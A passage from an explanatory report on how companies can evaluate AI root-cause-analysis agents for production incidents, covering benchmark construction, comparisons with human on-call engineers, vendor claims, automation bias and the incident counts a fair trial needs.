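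**Collecting the data.** Log stores delete old records, so the team should save the telemetry for each incident soon after it ends. The copy needs to cover a healthy period before the incident, the services involved and some that were not. It should also include records of deployments and configuration changes, which OpenRCA lacks. The team then removes anything written after the alert, such as tickets, chat messages and the postmortem, and clears the agent's memory of the incident. Otherwise the agent may look up the answer.

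The agent should receive the original alert or complaint, however vague. If an engineer rewrites it with hindsight, the new wording will probably hint at the cause.

To write the answer key, two engineers can independently record the cause of each incident and the evidence for it, then discuss any differences. They should decide in advance how specific an answer must be. For the telescope shop, "the payment service's cache was full" might be enough, but "the payment service failed" would not. As in RCAtlas, a more specific answer should count as correct. If the engineers cannot find the cause in the saved telemetry, the case belongs in the group with missing evidence.

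Huang and colleagues let their agent learn from the earliest 80% of incidents and tested it on the rest. A company should likewise test its agent on incidents that happened after its playbooks and rules were written, because a rule written after an incident will help the agent solve that incident. Once engineers have used a test incident to improve the agent, they can replace that incident with a new one.

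The agent should attempt each test case at least three times with the permissions it will have in production. A plain coding agent with the same model is worth running for comparison, as is a simple rule that blames the metric with the largest change. If the product does not beat both, the company has little reason to pay for it. Someone should also confirm that the agent's queries returned data, because a broken connection can be mistaken for a bad diagnosis.

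For each case, the team records whether the agent was right, wrong or undecided, and keeps the full answer. A single average would not show whether the agent named the wrong component or gave a vague reason.

If the agent solves 14 of the 20 ordinary incidents, it scores 70%, but with so few incidents its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If it correctly finds no fault in all 10 healthy cases, it could still invent a cause in as many as a quarter of such cases. Repeated runs on the same incidents show how consistent the agent is, but they barely narrow these ranges because they don't add new incidents.

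To compare two agents, the team should look at the incidents where only one of them was right. Suppose agent A alone solves five incidents and agent B alone solves one. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The team would need more incidents before choosing A for its accuracy, and until then it could reasonably choose based on cost or speed.

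## Comparing agents with human on-call engineers

An agent that solves 70% of a company's past incidents may be better or worse than the engineers it works with. Comparing them requires people to attempt the same incidents. Most benchmarks have no human score, but two studies gave people and models the same questions. Both tested metric reading, which is only one part of an investigation.

### Fifty alerts from a test shop

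*AIOps for Reliability* (Szandała, 2025) compares a team of site reliability engineers with three models at diagnosing faults in a small online shop built for the study. The shop had three application servers, a cache, and a database with a live copy. Eight scenarios, such as a dead cache, a slow network or a release with a memory leak, produced 50 alerts. For each alert, the engineers and the models received the previous five minutes of metrics and had to name the root cause in one sentence. They then repeated the task with a list of the eight possible causes.

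| | Right without the list | Right with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 31 of 50 (62%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29 of 50 (58%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| GPT-4o | 26 of 50 (52%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Mistral Small | 22 of 50 (44%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

Without the list, the engineers solved two more alerts than Gemini, the best model. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 74% for the engineers and from 44% to 71% for Gemini, so either could be better. With the list, the engineers led Gemini by four alerts. Even if they solved every alert Gemini solved and four more, which is the case that favours them most, a four-to-none split would occur by chance about one time in eight. Their lead of 11 alerts over Mistral Small is much harder to explain by chance.

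One of the eight scenarios was a harmless surge of customers. Without the list, the engineers recognised two of the six surges and the models recognised none. The models mostly blamed the network, and Gemini and Mistral sometimes suspected an attack. The engineers could tell a surge from a slow network by checking the lag between the original database and its copy, which grows when the network slows but not when more customers arrive.

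The list described the surge as "not an incident", and with that hint the engineers and all three models each recognised four of the six. The original prompt therefore seems to have caused part of the models' difficulty, because it described the incidents as deliberately introduced problems. Similarly, agents in the Causely study invented incidents mostly when the question mentioned an alert.

The engineers and models took slightly different tests, since the engineers read the metrics as line charts. Szandała does not say how many engineers took part. They seem to have seen the same 50 alerts in both rounds, so practice may explain part of their improvement.

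The three models are now several generations old, and Szandała chose them partly because they were free and fast, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current agent would perform. The engineers' score is still informative. With only five minutes of metrics, professionals misdiagnosed more than a third of these alerts, so an agent could match them without being right every time.

### ARFBench's questions about real incidents

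*ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) has 750 multiple-choice questions about metrics from 63 real incidents at Datadog. The easiest ask whether a metric is behaving abnormally. Others ask when the anomaly began or how large it is, and the hardest compare two metrics, for example to determine which changed first. None of the questions asks for the root cause. A language model drafted most of the answer choices using the engineers' chat messages from the incidents, and the researchers corrected them.

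Two experts in monitoring data averaged 72.7%, two other researchers averaged 69.7%, and GPT-5 scored 62.7%. All four people were time-series researchers at Datadog, so they may not be typical of on-call engineers.

The gap is also smaller than these figures suggest, because the people answered only 188 of the 750 questions. GPT-5 got 130 of those 188 right, or 69.1%, which cuts the experts' lead from 10 points to 3.6 and the other researchers' lead to 0.6. GPT-5's score on the 188 questions has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and probably more, since many questions come from the same incident. ARFBench therefore doesn't establish that people are better at this task than GPT-5.

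The easiest questions barely distinguish a good reader from one who always chooses the most common answer, which would score 84.7%. GPT-5 scored 82.0% and the experts scored 89.3%.

The experts and the models tended to make different mistakes. The experts misread fine details or the instructions, which Xie and colleagues attribute partly to a tedious task and charts that were not interactive. The models lacked knowledge of the field or gave inconsistent answers. The test made the task harder for both than it is in real work, where an engineer can zoom in on a chart and an agent can run another query.

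*TimeRLM* (Zumarraga, Steno and colleagues, 2026) later tested GPT-5.5 on the 306 questions about the properties of a single anomaly. It scored 59.5% when it saw a chart and 61.4% when it could also analyse the data with code over several turns. On these questions, GPT-5 had scored 55.9%, the experts 67.7% and the other researchers 63.2%. GPT-5.5 is closer than GPT-5 to the human scores, but those scores come from only 76 of the 306 questions.

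Newer versions have not always scored higher. Datadog's *ARFBench Multimodal Time Series Reasoning Leaderboard* lists GPT-5.4 at 61.3% overall, slightly below GPT-5. GPT-5.5 predates the GPT-6 models that did best on RCAtlas.

Zumarraga and colleagues also found that multiple-choice questions can hide imprecise answers. In their test with artificial anomalies, GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 out of 1 when asked whether an anomaly in a chart began before or after a given time. When it had to mark the anomaly's exact span, it scored only 0.33 for overlap with the correct span. This rose to 0.68 when it could query the data with code. A production agent can also query its data, so a test that shows a model one chart may underestimate the agent.

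### Why 87.2% is a ceiling

Xie and colleagues also calculated how well an expert and a model might do together. They counted a question as solved if either one had answered it correctly, which gave 87.2%, or 164 of the 188 questions. This figure assumes a judge who always knows which answer is right. No expert in the study saw the model's answers and chose between them.

The experts averaged about 137 right answers and GPT-5 had 130. If the expert in the pair had the average score, the questions divide roughly as follows:

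| Who was right | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 103 |
| Only the expert | 34 |
| Only GPT-5 | 27 |
| Neither | 24 |

(The paper names GPT-5 as the model in one place and the researchers' own model in another, but the two scored almost the same on these questions.)

A judge who always chose correctly between the expert's answer and GPT-5's would get 103 + 34 + 27 = 164 questions right. Tossing a coin on the 61 questions where only one was right would give 103 + 30.5 = 133.5 on average, or 71%, slightly worse than the expert alone. To benefit from GPT-5, the expert would have to pick the right answer on more than 34 of those 61 questions (56%). ARFBench did not test whether experts can do that.

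Adding a second expert would raise the best achievable score by about as much as adding the model does. The two experts were both wrong on only 23 of the 188 questions, so a perfect judge choosing between their answers would score 165 / 188, or 87.8%. This supports getting a second opinion but doesn't show that a model's opinion is better than a colleague's, although the model has the practical advantage of being available in the middle of the night.

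### Time saved in the field

Neither test measured how quickly a company restores its service. Reports from companies that use agents do cover time, but most of these companies built the agent they describe.

The claim that Grafana's assistant finds root causes 3.5 times faster than on-call engineers comes from a single incident described in Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026). The assistant found the cause in eight minutes and the on-call team in 28. Both worked on the same failure at the same time, which makes the comparison fairer than one between different incidents. But Grafana Labs sells the tool and picked the example, and it does not say how often the assistant was slower or wrong.

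The engineers spent most of the 28 minutes working out whether their own release was responsible. They also reverted releases and restarted servers, which can restore a service before anyone knows the cause. Grafana Labs does not report when the service recovered or whether the assistant's answer helped.

Shan and Ratchford write that Datadog's agent reduces the time to resolve incidents by "up to 95%". They give no baseline, number of incidents or typical reduction. One incident that took three minutes instead of an hour would justify the phrase, even if every other incident took as long as before. The results they present from Datadog's internal benchmark of real incidents compare versions of the agent, not the agent with engineers.

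*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes eight on-call engineers at AWS who used an agent for 17 weeks, during which the team received 232 tickets. The agent usually posted its first comment within about 36 seconds. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that the team resolved incidents faster, but they give no figures from before the team began using the agent.

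Their weekly figures do not show a clear improvement either. The weekly average time to resolve a ticket from an automatic alarm varied from less than a day to almost 13 days. Combining the weekly figures gives an average of about 4.2 days for the first eight weeks and 4.7 days for the next nine. For customers' tickets, the average rose from about 7.8 to 9.6 days. These times include repairs and waiting, so a faster diagnosis could easily go unnoticed. D'Antonio and Xie say they wanted to measure the time to diagnosis, but the ticket system did not record it.

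Meta's report on its own agent, *Diviner*, has the strongest field evidence. It measures the time from detecting an incident to mitigation, when the harm to users stops. Among teams that had written diagnostic guides for the agent, this time was about 52% shorter (95% confidence interval 46% to 58%) in incidents where engineers used the agent. The difference was only 0 to 10% among teams that had not written guides.

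Meta did not assign the agent to incidents at random, and *Diviner* acknowledges that the comparison may reflect differences in incidents, staffing or monitoring. A team that writes good guides for an agent probably also has well-organised engineers. The confidence interval does not account for these differences.

The agent found the exact cause in 45% of the scored cases and a useful direction in 60%. Engineers' estimated effort before mitigation fell by only about 15%. The agent alone seems unlikely to have halved the time, although a useful lead can save a lot of time even without a full diagnosis.

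*KRCA* (2026) describes an agent at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that identified both the faulty service and the type of failure in 82% of 483 emergency incidents. The paper also reports an earlier average of about 52 minutes to locate a root cause. That average covers failures, whereas the 483 incidents include problems that engineers may have stopped before they became failures, so the two figures cannot be combined to estimate the time saved.

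### How six practitioners judged agents' reports

In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) studied whether people find an agent's report useful. Six practitioners at Westermo, which makes network equipment, judged reports on two failed overnight tests. Diagnosing a test failure is similar to diagnosing a production incident, because someone has to find the cause in logs from several devices.

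For each of the two failures, the practitioners read one report from a single agent and one from a group of specialised agents, all running on GPT-5.4. They preferred the single agent's report on one failure and the group's on the other. The single agent took about 40 seconds and cost about $0.07 per report, while the group took about 130 seconds and cost roughly twice as much. A company therefore has little reason to start with the more complicated design.

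The practitioners particularly valued the log lines that the agents quoted as evidence, which gave them a place to start even when they rejected the agent's conclusion. They found the agents' stated confidence hard to interpret and the step-by-step reasoning unnatural to read. They saw little benefit for familiar failures, but thought the reports could help less experienced colleagues or people facing an unfamiliar problem.

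The study had no independently confirmed causes to check the reports against and did not time anyone doing the work by hand, so it can't show that the reports were correct or saved time. It is more useful as advice on how to write such reports. The evidence should be easy to find and link to the original logs, and the reasoning can stay hidden until someone wants it.

### Accepting a wrong diagnosis

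One of the Westermo practitioners worried that if the agent reports that something looks normal, "you might not even think about looking there". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny, can make a wrong diagnosis worse than none, because an engineer who would have found the cause without the agent may stop looking for it.

The ARFBench figures show how accepting a model's wrong answers could cancel out the benefit of its right ones. GPT-5 was right on about 27 questions that the expert missed, and wrong on about 34 that the expert answered correctly. Suppose the expert sees GPT-5's answers and accepts two-thirds of the 27 correct ones, gaining 18 right answers. If the expert also accepts half of the 34 wrong ones, they lose 17, for a net gain of one. If they accept only a quarter of the wrong ones, the net gain is nine or 10.

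There is less evidence on how often engineers defer to agents. Szandała warns about automation bias but did not measure it. The incident in Grafana Labs' article began with a database query that an AI tool had written. The query worked in a test environment and passed what the engineer calls a thorough review, then overloaded the production database. Here people approved faulty AI output, but reviewers also miss faults in code that people write.

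The AWS team had a better experience. Its agent once proposed a runbook step that told engineers to check a log file that did not exist in that system, and a reviewer rejected the change. D'Antonio and Xie say that review kept all incorrect information out of the runbooks, but they could only count the mistakes that somebody noticed.

As a simple precaution, the engineer can write down a first hypothesis before opening the agent's report. This takes little time and makes it obvious when the report has changed the engineer's mind. An engineer who has no hypothesis yet can start with the agent's evidence and read its conclusion afterwards. A company can test whether this reduces wrong diagnoses.

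### Designing a fair comparison

A company can compare engineers working alone, the agent working alone, and engineers working with the agent. The most useful comparison is between engineers with the agent and engineers without it, because someone still has to act on a read-only agent's report.

An engineer who has solved an incident cannot investigate it again as if it were new. The company can deal with this by dividing the engineers into two groups of similar experience and shuffling the incidents before numbering them:

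| | Odd-numbered incidents | Even-numbered incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers in group A | Without the agent | With the agent |
| Engineers in group B | With the agent | Without the agent |
| Agent | Alone | Alone |

One engineer from each group investigates each incident, one with the agent and the other without it. Every engineer works with the agent on some incidents and without it on others, so a difference in skill between the groups largely cancels out.

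**Incidents and access.** The comparison can use the recorded incidents described in the previous section, including the false alarms. Nobody who worked on an incident should investigate it again. Engineers and the agent need the same alert, telemetry, runbooks and source code, but the format can differ, since engineers work best with charts they can zoom and an agent works best with queries.

Timing starts at the alert in all three cases and includes any wait for the agent. Everyone has the same limit, perhaps 30 minutes. Meta's agent typically needed seven minutes to produce a useful hypothesis and about 15 to reach a conclusion. An engineer may have solved an easy incident by then. The company should record when each investigation first reached the right component and when it finished.

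A **wrong lead** is a suspected cause that an agent or engineer investigated but that had no part in the failure. The company can count wrong leads from the query records and add up the minutes spent on them. Two investigations may both reach the right answer in 20 minutes, but one was more dangerous if the agent or engineer proposed restarting a healthy database during it.

Two engineers should judge the answers without knowing which came from the agent. An agent's writing style is easy to recognise, so someone else should first reduce every answer to the component, the cause and the supporting evidence. The judges should also agree in advance on what counts as correct. Before running its agent on Kubernetes failures, *ARGUS* (2026) similarly fixed a list of the kinds of tools an experienced engineer would consult for each failure, so that the list could not be adjusted to suit the agent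 afterwards.

Engineers who work with the agent should receive the same reports it produced when working alone. The company then knows which engineers received a wrong report and can directly measure how often they accept one. For example, if the agent was wrong on 30 incidents, and engineers solved 18 of those without it but only 12 with it, the wrong reports probably misled some of the engineers.

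A company can also run a trial on live incidents by having a program randomly decide, for each alert, whether the engineer gets the agent's report. The company should compare all the incidents assigned a report with all those that weren't, even if some engineers ignored the report. The trial can measure how quickly the service recovered, which can't be measured from a recording. It would also remove the main doubt about Meta's figures, because random assignment makes the two sets of incidents similar on average. The drawback is that each incident gives only one result.

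### How many incidents the comparison needs

As in a comparison of two agents, only the incidents that exactly one of the two engineers solves count.

Suppose the engineer with the agent is the only one to succeed in 25% of incidents, and the engineer without it is the only one in 10%. Let D be the share of incidents where exactly one succeeds, here 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35, and let d be the difference, here 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. The number of incidents needed is approximately:

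n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²))² / d²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real one. In this example, n = (1.96 × 0.592 + 0.84 × 0.572)² / 0.0225, or about 120 incidents. Smaller differences require many more:

| Only the engineer with the agent succeeds | Only the engineer without it succeeds | Difference | Incidents needed (rounded) |
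|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 20 points | 80 |
| 25% | 10% | 15 points | 120 |
| 20% | 10% | 10 points | 230 |
| 15% | 10% | 5 points | 780 |
| 17% | 13% | 4 points | 1,470 |

The difference in the last row equals the engineers' lead over Gemini without the list in Szandała's study. If the engineers and Gemini disagreed as often as in that row, the study would have needed almost 1,500 alerts instead of 50 to test such a lead reliably.

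A trial with 120 incidents requires 240 investigations. At 30 minutes each, they take 120 hours, or 15 hours for each of eight engineers. This is a lot of work for an on-call team, but a small burden compared with the harm of relying on a bad agent for a year. The formula assumes that the incidents are independent, so ten recurrences of one fault should not count as ten incidents.

A live trial that assigned half its incidents to the agent would need about 240 incidents to detect a rise in correct diagnoses from 70% to 85%. The AWS team received almost that many tickets in 17 weeks, although one incident sometimes produced several tickets.

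With only 20 incidents, a paired comparison can detect little. Even if every difference favoured the agent, there would have to be at least six of them to make chance an unlikely explanation. A company with so few incidents can still learn from the agent's wrong leads, because a single case in which the agent led an engineer to abandon the right answer may reveal a problem with its report that the team can fix.
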